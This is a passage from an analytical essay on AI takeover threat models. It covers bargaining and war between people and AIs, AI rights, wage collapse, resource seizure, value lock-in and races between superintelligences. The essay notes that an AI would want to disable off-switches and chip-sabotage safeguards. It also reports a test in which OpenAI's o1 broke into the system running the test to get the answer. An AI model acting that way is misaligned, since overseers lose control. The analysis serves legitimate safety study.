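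One possible solution is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. People could still make them work, but would have to treat them a little better. Suppose this arrangement gives people a payoff of 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs would obey, because fighting back would bring them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement fails. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the AIs, so they would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also know that people could take the right away later.

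Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. A mutual promise never to attack would be useless, since the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But a court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one that trades some computing time for a new vaccine. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue over injuries (tort law) stops the other party from getting better terms by threatening to wreck the AI.

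In the paper's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack. An AI with money and customers also has something to lose, so fines and bans could begin to deter it. The paper's proposal excludes rights to privacy, self-copying and self-improvement, because each could make AIs more dangerous.

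Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. If either side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking first. The paper therefore recommends granting the rights early, while AIs are weak and people could easily exploit them. An AI would have more reason to trust people who had passed up that opportunity.

In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can give people a stake in peace, but weak evidence about how a party would act if it could seize everything with almost no losses.

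The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, but this doesn't matter much. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 if the AI values each trade at more than 99.94% of the one before. With one trade a day, the AI would only have to value a trade a year from now at about 80% of one today.

A more serious problem is that the model gives the AI a single gain from war but gains from peace that never end. An AI that won would keep working. If it could gain 2 per round on its own, using what it had taken, the total gain from peace would overtake that from war only after 5,000 trades instead of 1,667. If it could gain 3 or more, peace would never overtake war. The argument holds only if people remain worth more to the AI as partners than their resources would be worth without them.

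The AI must also be unable to predict when its trade with people will end. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation is stable only if the trading has no fixed final round. An AI that expected to stop needing people in five years would know roughly when to expect that round.

### When the AI is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein agree that giving an AI rights makes no difference if it can defeat people while losing almost nothing and has nothing to gain from them. "We are dead either way," they write. They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could be in this position. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful, and that worked too quickly for anyone to sabotage the factories and power stations it wanted.

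The bargaining model suggests that people could fare badly long before that. An AI that had a 99.9% chance of winning a fight, and would lose 0.1% of the stakes by fighting, would leave people at most 0.2% of the stakes in a settlement. If trade with people were worth another 3% of the stakes to the AI, people would get at most 3.2%. That might be enough to live on, but people would have very little say in anything the AI cared about.

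Even unreliable safeguards could help a lot. Suppose people had an off-switch with a 30% chance of working, which cut the AI's chance of winning to about 70%. Even without any gains from trade, people could then hope to keep about 30% in a settlement. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI far more than people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. People would need to test such systems regularly, because the AI would have a strong reason to disable them before showing any hostility.

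Rights could also make the eventual war worse. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer had any reason to cooperate. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. The penalty would depend on how much the offence helped the AI escape control, even if the offence had not yet caused any harm.

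This is sensible, but it works only while courts and police are stronger than the AI. An AI that expected to be beyond punishment in two years might treat a fine as a business expense. The proposal looks most useful while AIs are dangerous but not yet dominant. That period could last for decades if AI progress is slow, and people could use it to strengthen their position, but in a very fast takeoff it might end before a legislature could pass the bill.

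### Whether people would like the compromise

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AIs with goals unlike ours to compromise with people more often than fight them. His argument, like Fearon's model, is based on the idea that war is wasteful, so a deal can leave both sides better off. People who picture an AI takeover as a sudden massacre tend to show that an AI could win and then assume it would attack, without considering whether a deal would serve it better.

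His view is more convincing if there are many AIs with different goals. They would need rules to protect their property from each other, and might hesitate to violate those rules by taking people's property if each thought it could be the next victim. But they could also agree on rules that protected only AIs, as human societies have often had property laws that excluded groups of people.

Even if AIs would compromise, the result could be terrible for people. In the 95% example, every deal that avoids war leaves people with 7% or less. A peaceful compromise might let people survive but not choose their own leaders, and the AI might sincerely consider it a good bargain for both sides.

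Even with a small share, people could be richer than they are now if the economy grew enough, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They might reasonably prefer this to a war they would probably lose. But they would depend on continued payments from an AI that got stronger every year, and by Powell's reasoning it could renegotiate the deal whenever its position improved.

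The people who negotiated the deal might also do much better than everyone else. Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker and explicitly sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the costs. Leaders can benefit from a peace at others' expense in the same way. An AI that needed one government's cooperation might offer the officials wealth and long life in return for everyone else's independence. A foreign state or a company with a large enough lead could make the same offer.

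Barnett may well be right about violence, but that offers little reassurance about control. An estimate of how likely AIs are to start a war should not be treated as an estimate of how likely people are to stay in charge.

### Judging the terms in a real gap

When assessing a real gap, it is most useful to know how much the stronger side would lose in a war compared with everything it could win. If the weaker side can destroy things the stronger side values, it has a good chance of a tolerable settlement even if it would certainly lose a war. New weapons that let the stronger side win with little damage to what it values should make an assessor more pessimistic, even if relations are friendly and nobody is making threats.

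The assessor should compare the expected shift in power with the destruction a war would cause. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a leading side whose chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points between negotiations is much less likely to provoke an attack than one whose chance rises by 30. Joint tests and war games would help show whether the two sides agree on these numbers. If experts on each side privately expect their side to win, war is more likely than either government probably thinks.

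A promise is worth more if someone can still enforce it after the leader has become stronger, for instance by seizing chips held abroad or using an off-switch that the weaker side regularly tests. A signed treaty that no one could enforce in this way should hardly change the judgement about whether a settlement beats fighting.

Past deals may be the best evidence of where a relationship is heading. If the weaker party has had to accept worse terms at each renewal, and the concessions include chips, inspection rights or control over its own AI, it is probably losing its independence peacefully, which an assessor watching only for signs of war would miss.

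## Whether the weaker party is worth more as a trading partner

A leader that could take what it wants with little fighting may still do better by buying it. A neighbour that sells it useful goods every year can be worth more to it than the same neighbour in ruins. How much this protects a much weaker party depends on what the leader would lose without that party's goods.

### Comparative advantage

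A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing that task than the other party would, even if the other party does it better. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024):

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
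| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make ten hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs.

Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both save time.

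The result holds however large the gap is. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up more buns per hot dog than Sylvania. But the same swap would now save Freedonia 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, and arranging the deal would take longer than that. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* points out that an AI could often finish a job before anyone had explained it to a person. The essay adds that jobs use up materials and equipment, which their owners would rather give to whoever makes the better product from them. The hot dog example leaves this out by treating hours of work as the only scarce resource.

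### Wages that may not buy food

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. If a machine can do a day of somebody's work for ten cents, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than ten cents for it. The worker would still have a comparative advantage in something, but wouldn't earn enough to buy food.

How far wages would fall depends on what stays scarce. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Employers in this economy pay a worker no more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing the worker takes *α* units of computing power, and each unit produces goods worth *A*, the wage can't exceed *α* × *A*. In the long run *α* and *A* both settle at fixed values, so wages don't collapse. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's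 view that average wages would be higher than before AGI "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources".

People's share of income would still shrink towards zero, because their wages would level off while computing power kept growing. This is a form of the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Restrepo also explains why people and AI would not divide the essential work between them. If only people did some essential task, it would hold back the rest of the economy as computing power grew, so AI would have to do that task too. People might be left with work the economy can grow without, such as crafts, literature and hospitality. This would also weaken them politically, because a government or an AI would not have to negotiate if they went on strike.

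Land and energy are also scarce, and including them worsens the outlook for wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett uses a standard formula in which output is proportional to *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *L* is labour (including AI), *K* is machines and buildings, *W* is land, and the exponents sum to 1. If labour and machines both grow *x*-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by *x*^(−*c*). With *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter.

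Better technology could outweigh this for a long time, but Barnett argues that it can't improve forever. Eventually, AIs might bid up the price of land until a person's wages no longer bought enough food. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but these all depend on someone stronger respecting their property or choosing to pay them.

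The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful about jobs. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he observes that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. That record is reassuring about machines that can each do a few things, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could learn a new task as soon as somebody thought of it.

### Why the powerful trade today

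Nothing in the hot dog example stops Freedonia from invading Sylvania. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, or about 4%, and the calculation leaves out what it could gain by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky compares the weaker side to horses after the arrival of the car. Horses could still pull carts, but feeding them was not always profitable.

The economist Garett Jones has argued from experience that a much stronger party would still choose to trade. Some countries and companies are already vastly more powerful than others, and the powerful ones mostly buy from the weak instead of destroying them. Jones suggested that this was evidence against superintelligence leading to disaster.

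One reply is that powerful countries trade with weaker ones instead of conquering them because people are currently a country's most valuable resource. Most of the value of production goes to workers, and people are hard to steal, since they resist, hide, flee or work badly. The United States could probably defeat Mexico's army, but governing an angry population and losing a major trading partner would outweigh the land and minerals it gained.

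AGI could make conquering a weaker party more profitable than trading with it. If machines can do people's work, the work becomes cheap, while the land, minerals and energy that machines need become expensive. People would then get most of their income from property, which is much easier to steal than labour. An invader could remove the inhabitants, put its own machines to work and still have everything it used to trade for. An oil field is already easier to profit from seizing than a city full of software companies, because the invader can pump the oil with a small crew of its own.

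Jones is right that a large gap in power does not by itself lead to conquest. But the powerful parties he points to all still need other people's work, so we cannot infer much from their restraint about what they would do without that need. This does not prove that they would attack, since war would still harm them in other ways.

### Thompson's model of an AI that steals

In November 2025, the economist Henry Thompson published a model of when a misaligned superintelligence that wants resources would take everything people have. In the model, people produce zinc, which the AI wants. The model has four stages, and each removes a protection that people had in the one before. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed the model as a contribution to a literature that needs more such models, but not as the final word.

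In the first stage, governments can still punish the AI. It gains most by stealing the zinc, gains less by buying it, and loses if it steals and then suffers sanctions. It will therefore buy the zinc if it believes people would impose the sanctions, which they would do only if the theft would hurt them more than imposing sanctions would. If punishing a theft would lose them 10, the threat is believable when the theft itself would lose them 50, but when it would lose them only 5, the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate minor thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. A clever AI could presumably keep each theft too small for people to punish.

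In the second stage, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but other AIs nearby are equally strong. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything will lose its producers, so it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Competition between AIs could therefore protect people even if none of the AIs cares about them. But this works only if the rivals have a use for those people. A miner who emigrates has to leave the mine behind, and if machines can do the mining, a rival may not need the miner. The AIs could also agree not to compete.

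### The monopolist's encompassing interest

In the third stage, one AI rules everyone, so people have nowhere to go and it can take what it likes. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an encompassing interest in its subjects, meaning a stake in what they produce. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who plans to stay takes only a share each year, because villagers who lose their whole harvest won't plant another.

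The AI's choice depends on four payoffs:

- ***S*** is what it gains in the period when it takes everything.
- ***T*** is what it gains in each period if it only taxes people.
- ***s*** is what it gains in each later period after it has taken everything.
- ***E*** is what it gains in each period by buying zinc fairly.

Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. The AI therefore never trades, because taxing always gives it more than buying does. In the model's hopeful result, a powerful AI would tax people and leave them enough to keep working.

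Let *δ* be the AI's discount factor, or how much it values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). Taking everything is worth *S* at once plus *δs*/(1 − *δ*) from later periods. The AI prefers to tax if

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Suppose *S* = 100, *T* = 20 and *s* = 5. The condition is then *δ* ≥ 80/95, or about 0.84. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 200 by taxing and 145 by taking everything, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.8, it gets 100 by taxing and 120 by taking everything, so it takes everything.

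Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if one of these impatient AIs became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything for next year.

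But even a long-lived AI may not be patient in this sense, because its patience also depends on what it could do with the resources now. If it could double whatever it held within a year, as a fully automated economy might, 100 units now would be worth 200 next year. Its discount factor would effectively be 0.5 a year, and it would steal unless the tax grew nearly as fast as its investments. With the numbers above, any return on investment over about 19% a year makes theft the better choice. An AI that saw a 20% chance each year of losing control to a rival would also have less reason to wait, because it could not count on collecting its taxes.

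### When the AI can use the land itself

In the example, *s* is only 5 because people who have lost everything produce little, and the AI has no other way to use what it took. If the AI instead fills the seized land with its own machines and runs them on the seized energy, so that *s* = 60, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 80/40 = 2. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so the condition can no longer be met.

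In this case, an AI that plans for the distant future has more reason to replace people early. With a discount factor of 0.99, taxing them is worth 2,000 and taking everything is worth 6,040.

This case goes beyond Thompson's model, which assumes that *T* is greater than *s*. Under that assumption, the required discount factor is always below 1, so a sufficiently patient AI will tax. If *s* equals or exceeds *T*, no AI will tax, however patient it is. The table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 20.

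| What the AI gets each period after taking everything (*s*) | Discount factor it needs to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | Impossible |

Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. This is a good reply if only computing power is scarce. But if the AI is short of land and energy, people use up some of what it needs, and it could build simple machines to make zinc without diverting computing power from designing spacecraft.

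The model is therefore most useful for the period when an AI, or a government with AI, is already too strong to punish but can't yet replace people's work. During that period, the ruler has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive. Thompson suggests the ruler might even commit to a fixed tax rate, because people who trust the rate will produce more.

None of this would protect people from total control. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where the owner provides food, medicine and education because they raise the slaves' output. A population in that position could be comfortable, but it would decide nothing important and could not remove its ruler.

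### Making nothing until the buyer pays

In the fourth stage, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc and none expects to hold on to it. The AI therefore has no future taxes to lose by taking everything. But it can't steal zinc that people haven't produced yet, so they can produce just enough for themselves and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance.

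Suppose buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 8. The AI has to pay now and wait for delivery, so it will accept only if it values the later delivery at least 80% as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it leaves people alone with the little they have. In Thompson's model, people deliver as promised because if they didn't, the AI would take what it could from them.

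Thompson ranks this stage as the worst for people, although a patient AI pays them in full at this stage and the taxing monopolist never does. The more serious weakness is the model's assumption that people without a surplus aren't worth robbing. They would still occupy land and use water and sunlight, which they didn't make and can't withhold.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more the worse the harm was. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted, and he has assumed that it needs nothing from them.

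### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace argued in a 2023 essay that the common summary of this worry, that humans don't trade with ants, is misleading because ants could do plenty of work people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue to a crack in a wall. She estimates that a million-ant colony eats about $3 worth of food a day, and that for $5 it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

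On her account, the trade doesn't happen because nobody can explain the job to the ants. People couldn't offer them a plate of honey to leave the kitchen. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply. Benzell and Fradkin connect the same idea to Restrepo's paper in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* However capable an AI is, doing one job takes time it could spend on another, so it might have some use for people.

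Besides being able to talk, the two sides need to keep their bargains, and the weaker side needs a useful skill that nothing else supplies more cheaply. Grace herself accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can. Even if people could talk to ants, they would not hire them to clean pipes if a tiny robot could do it for less.

Usefulness has kept dogs and bees alive without giving them a say in how people treat them. Dogs understand people well enough to learn what earns a reward, but people own them and have bred them to be obedient. Beekeepers need bees, but they move the hives where they like, kill unproductive queens and take the honey. An AI that could alter people, or choose which of them had children, might likewise find it easier to make them compliant than to bargain with them.

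### Whether a far stronger AI would stay away

A third possibility is that the AI would ignore or avoid humans rather than trade with them or conquer them. Humans ignore most species, including nearly everything in the sea, and usually respond to jellyfish by swimming away. Greater power would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them, for example by finding energy elsewhere. On this view, an AI's power alone is no reason to expect conquest over avoidance.

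Humans leave plankton alone because they have no other use for the middle of the ocean. They have done much more harm to animals that lived where they wanted to farm, often without any hostility. Counting the species that humans leave alone therefore makes a weaker party look safer than it is. People's safety depends on whether the AI wants something where they live, and people live on most of the convenient land.

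Optimists answer that the solar system is so large that an AI could easily spare the Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth blocks only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. For an AI that had surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would be like Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, giving away $77. But Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI that cared nothing for people would likewise have no reason to accept even a tiny loss for them.

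He also doubts that every AI would be content with a modest amount of energy. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. Companies want AI that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It got into the system running the test, restarted the program and had it print the answer.

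Once an AI has the rest of the solar system, sparing the Earth would mean giving up only about a billionth of its income. It might do that if it cared about people even slightly, or if it expected to lose more by fighting them. This also slightly strengthens the optimists' case. But while the AI's machines are all on Earth, the land and energy that people use are a large part of everything within its reach. The most dangerous period may therefore come after machines can replace people's work but before they can expand beyond Earth.

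### What the weaker side makes, occupies and can withhold

Someone assessing a real gap should begin with what the weaker side makes and how long the leader would need to replace it, because the volume of trade is a poor guide to how well the weaker side is protected. A country that sells the leader $10 billion a year of specialised machines that the leader couldn't copy in ten years has much better protection than one that sells it $100 billion a year of clothes from factories it could replace in a year.

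The assessor should then estimate what the weaker side's land, minerals and energy would be worth to the leader if it controlled them. Suppose trade with a country saves the leader $50 billion a year, while the leader's own machines could earn $20 billion a year on that country's territory. The leader gains more from trading than from seizing the territory, even before counting the cost of an attack. If automation cuts the savings from trade to $5 billion and raises the value of the territory to $40 billion, trade no longer protects the country, although the volume of trade may not have changed. Falling wages alongside rising prices for land and electricity would suggest that such a change was under way.

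A leader could act on these figures without invading. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything in a post-AI world*, Leicht warns that Europeans could enjoy better and cheaper goods but become unable to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases. A government that watched only its citizens' living standards could miss this loss of power until the US made such demands.

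The weaker side's leverage also depends on whether it can withhold what it makes and whether its people can leave. Goods the leader can stockpile give little leverage, while regular repairs and spare parts give more. Skilled people can go abroad only while some other power is independent enough to protect them and has a reason to let them in. Weaker countries can keep these options open by agreeing in advance to accept each other's people and companies, and by not selling the know-how that would let the leader replace them. They can also buy shares in the leader's data centres and robot factories, but the shares protect them only if a court or government outside the leader's control can make the leader pay.

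## Whether control would last

A party that has beaten every rival doesn't yet have total control if someone can still remove it. Rulers with no equal in their own countries have lost power because they died, their subjects revolted, their officers turned on them, foreigners invaded, or nobody told them the truth until it was too late. Lock-in means that those in power can keep a state of affairs in place for a very long time. The AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that advanced technology could remove most of the things that have prevented lock-in, though he admits that this is one of the less developed parts of his thinking.

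### Death and succession

Dictators tend to avoid naming an heir, because the heir could build up support and remove them early. Even so, their regimes usually survive their deaths, at least in the short term. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). Regimes did worse after other kinds of exit, such as coups, partly because dictators who die in office are unusually secure. Good Authority reports that they had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways.

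A regime that is likely to survive any one handover of power is still likely to fall eventually. If it has an 87% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 50% chance of surviving five and a 25% chance of surviving ten. At 16 years per ruler, ten handovers take 160 years.

AI could make handovers of power unnecessary. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also let human rulers live much longer.

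The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep a ruler's aims the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that companies, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly. Copies of a ruler would also have different experiences and might come to disagree. Stalin trusted hardly anyone, and each copy of him would know that the others were just as ruthless.

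### Revolt and defection

Dictators face threats both from the people they rule and from the elites they rule with (Svolik 2012). Since the Second World War, insiders have overthrown many more dictators than popular uprisings have.

Surveillance and robot police could stop a revolt, but a ruler might eventually need neither. Forethought expects that most new minds will be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that people may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler would not have to watch a population designed to love him. But the people alive when he took over would not have been designed this way, so he would first need to control them by other means. People could also revolt later if the design sometimes failed and he had stopped looking for rebels.

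AI officers could remove the threat from insiders, but somebody has to be able to give them orders. If the ruler can change their loyalties, so can a thief who steals his passwords or an adviser who tricks him. If nobody can change them, the ruler can't revise his original instructions, even to correct mistakes.

### Outside rivals and bad information

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the threat to lasting control that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war. This threat would disappear if one party took over the whole world, at least until it settled other star systems. Forethought suggests star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. That would help the ruler stop rivals from taking distant territory, but it would also help a colony that wanted independence.

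Better forecasts could prevent many of the mistakes that bring rulers down. Forethought expects advanced AI to predict and manage floods, epidemics and political trouble, and an AI adviser has no career to protect by hiding bad news. But a ruler might train his AI advisers to agree with him, and without rivals or open debate he might never find out that they were wrong. People may even become able to alter their own minds so that no evidence can change a belief, and a ruler who did this would make bad decisions however good his information was.

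Hanson suspects that a world government would decay even if nobody attacked it. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), he observes that software and legal systems become more tangled and harder to change as they age. He also cites a 2023 study which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they got older. Those states relied on people, so they are weak evidence about a state run by machines. Software is a better comparison, and programmers almost always end up replacing large old systems with new ones written from scratch. A ruler who wanted his goals preserved exactly might be afraid to allow that.

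In *Beware Competent World Govt* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson worries more about a world government that works well but has bad values than about one that decays.

### The case that AGI makes lock-in feasible

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument for very long lock-in. They call a feature of the world locked in if people were quite uncertain about its long-run outcome before some moment and are much less uncertain afterwards. The world can keep changing in other ways.

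Forethought's summary of their argument starts with a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution forever. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
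4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions, which have learned and changed, still have the same goal.

Forethought compares the last step to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

Digital copies make this much more reliable than anything past rulers had. Suppose a government keeps five copies of the AGI, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a given year, and restores any damaged copy from the majority. The chance that most copies fail in the same year is about one in 100,000. With eleven copies, it is about one in two billion. The calculation doesn't cover faults that the copies have in common, such as a misunderstanding of the constitution in the original AGI, which every copy would share.

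The argument also requires that developers can give an AGI a complicated goal and confirm that it has that goal, that the AGI stays competent as the world changes, and that no outside power is strong enough to overthrow it.

Hanson questions whether an AGI's values would be separate enough from the rest of its mind to stay fixed while it learned. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, describes a similar unsolved problem: an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or learns for many years, needs a way to know that the result will still serve its original goals. Reloading the original agent helps only if it can understand what its successors are doing. If Madison were revived, he could say what he had meant by free speech, but he would need a lot of explanation before he could judge a case about AI-generated propaganda.

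Hanson also objects that lasting values matter only if their holder first takes over the world, and he is sceptical of the sudden takeoff he thinks this would require. This is a fair objection to claims that lock-in is likely, but Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that it is technically feasible. A party that became dominant gradually, for example by outgrowing everyone else, could also lock in its values as well as one that became dominant suddenly.

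Karnofsky adds that a society which could lock itself in might decide not to. But it would have to keep making that decision, and a single decision to lock itself in might be permanent. If the chance of such a decision were 1% each decade, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 63%.

Lock-in is also possible without total control by one party. For example, an AGI could enforce free elections and human rights, which many people would welcome. The important questions about a power gap are whose wishes the AGI enforces and whether those people can be outvoted.

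### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

An AI that wanted to take over would face its own version of the delegation problem. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this might stop it from trying. He places Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips in a world where the stronger can take everything from the weaker.

In Gans's model, a paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by building specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. Once switched on, this second AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the second AI on. It might still build research AIs, because they don't gain power and it can cut off their resources.

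Gans considers two ways the danger could return. First, the paperclip AI might design a helper whose goal is to hand over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep gathering power. Second, the AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goal. Gans accepts that this would bring the danger back and says his paper can't settle whether such self-improvement is possible.

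In his model of an AI that steals, Thompson assumes the opposite, that a superintelligence is strong enough to control any sub-agents. He calls this a harder case. An AI that understands other AIs far better than people do might well have that much control.

Gans's result also depends on the helper being certain to take everything for itself. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 10 tons of paperclips by holding back and 1,000 tons if a helper seizes the world for it. If there is even a 5% chance that the helper stays loyal, switching it on yields 50 tons on average, more than the 10 tons from holding back. An AI with rivals might take that risk. People are building more powerful AI without having solved their own control problem, partly because they are afraid of what their rivals will build.

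Gans's argument is therefore a weak reason to expect restraint, but it does raise doubts about lock-in. If a superintelligence can make its successors keep its goals, it has less reason to hold back and a better chance of staying in control. If it can't, it might still seize power by mistake and then lose it to its own creations, which would not help the people it had already disempowered.

### One superintelligence or several

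If several superintelligences appear, one might eliminate the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival begins later and needs some time to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the rival is 60 days behind, an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three. The rival's defence would be ready on day 63, long after the attack is ready on day 6. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, its defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and both AIs survive. The length of takeoff makes no difference as long as it is the same for both.

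Under the model, someone who expected lags of months but attack and defence times of days should put the chance of a single winner above 90%. Leading AI companies are months apart. But the model comes from computer security, where one good attack can disable a system completely. If the leader also had to destroy data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, preparing an attack could take the two to five years that Pimpale estimated for disarming a nuclear rival. A rival only a few months behind would then have plenty of time to prepare a defence.

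The leader must also want to attack. Suppose it values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack if its chance of success is above 25%. If the rival could punish a failed attack so severely that the leader valued that outcome at −60, the chance would have to be above 62.5%. If the leader valued a failed attack at 40, the same as leaving its rival alone, any chance of success would be enough.

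More rivals make a single winner less likely. If a leader has an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, it has a 59% chance of beating all of five rivals and a 35% chance of beating all of ten. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has reason to defend itself first, because a stronger AI may be about to attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour raising the cost of failed attacks, keeping AIs uncertain about each other's abilities, and finding and fixing software flaws early. They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, since each one makes it harder for people to detect and stop dangerous AI.

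They think several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single ruling AI has a 10% chance of being friendly, while around ten out of a hundred AIs would probably be on people's side. This would help people only if the friendly AIs could protect them from the rest, and if the AIs didn't fight so destructively that people died anyway.

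The model covers only one encounter and assumes that the AIs don't bargain. Even if several superintelligences survive that encounter, a later invention that makes attacks much easier could leave only one.

### Sharing control

Two or more AI-equipped powers might find a stable way to share the world. Karnofsky suggests they could divide up territory, including in space, and promise never to invade each other. In the past, a power that grew stronger could break such a promise. Forethought argues that AGI might make the promise enforceable, if two countries aligned all their military and police AIs with the treaty and each could verify that the other had done so. Neither country could then attack unless its own military AIs acted against the treaty they were aligned with.

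A treaty under which AI weapons refuse to fire first could solve the commitment problem that makes rising powers hard to trust, but it would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Each side would also need to know that the other had no secret robot army outside the treaty. Even a small secret force could be dangerous if all the other weapons refused to fire first.

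Powers could also share control without a treaty if defence were much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but new weapons eventually overcame both. Forethought thinks the advantage could become permanent once there is little left to invent. Until then, unequal growth could upset a balance between two powers. If two economies started equal and one grew two percentage points a year faster, it would be twice as large as the other in about 35 years.

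Shared control would be better than total control for people who could move from one power to the other or play the two against each other, but it might be no better for everyone else. Two dictators could write a treaty requiring each to return the other's refugees and help put down revolts, and an AGI would enforce those clauses as reliably as its ban on war.

### Telling temporary dominance from lasting control

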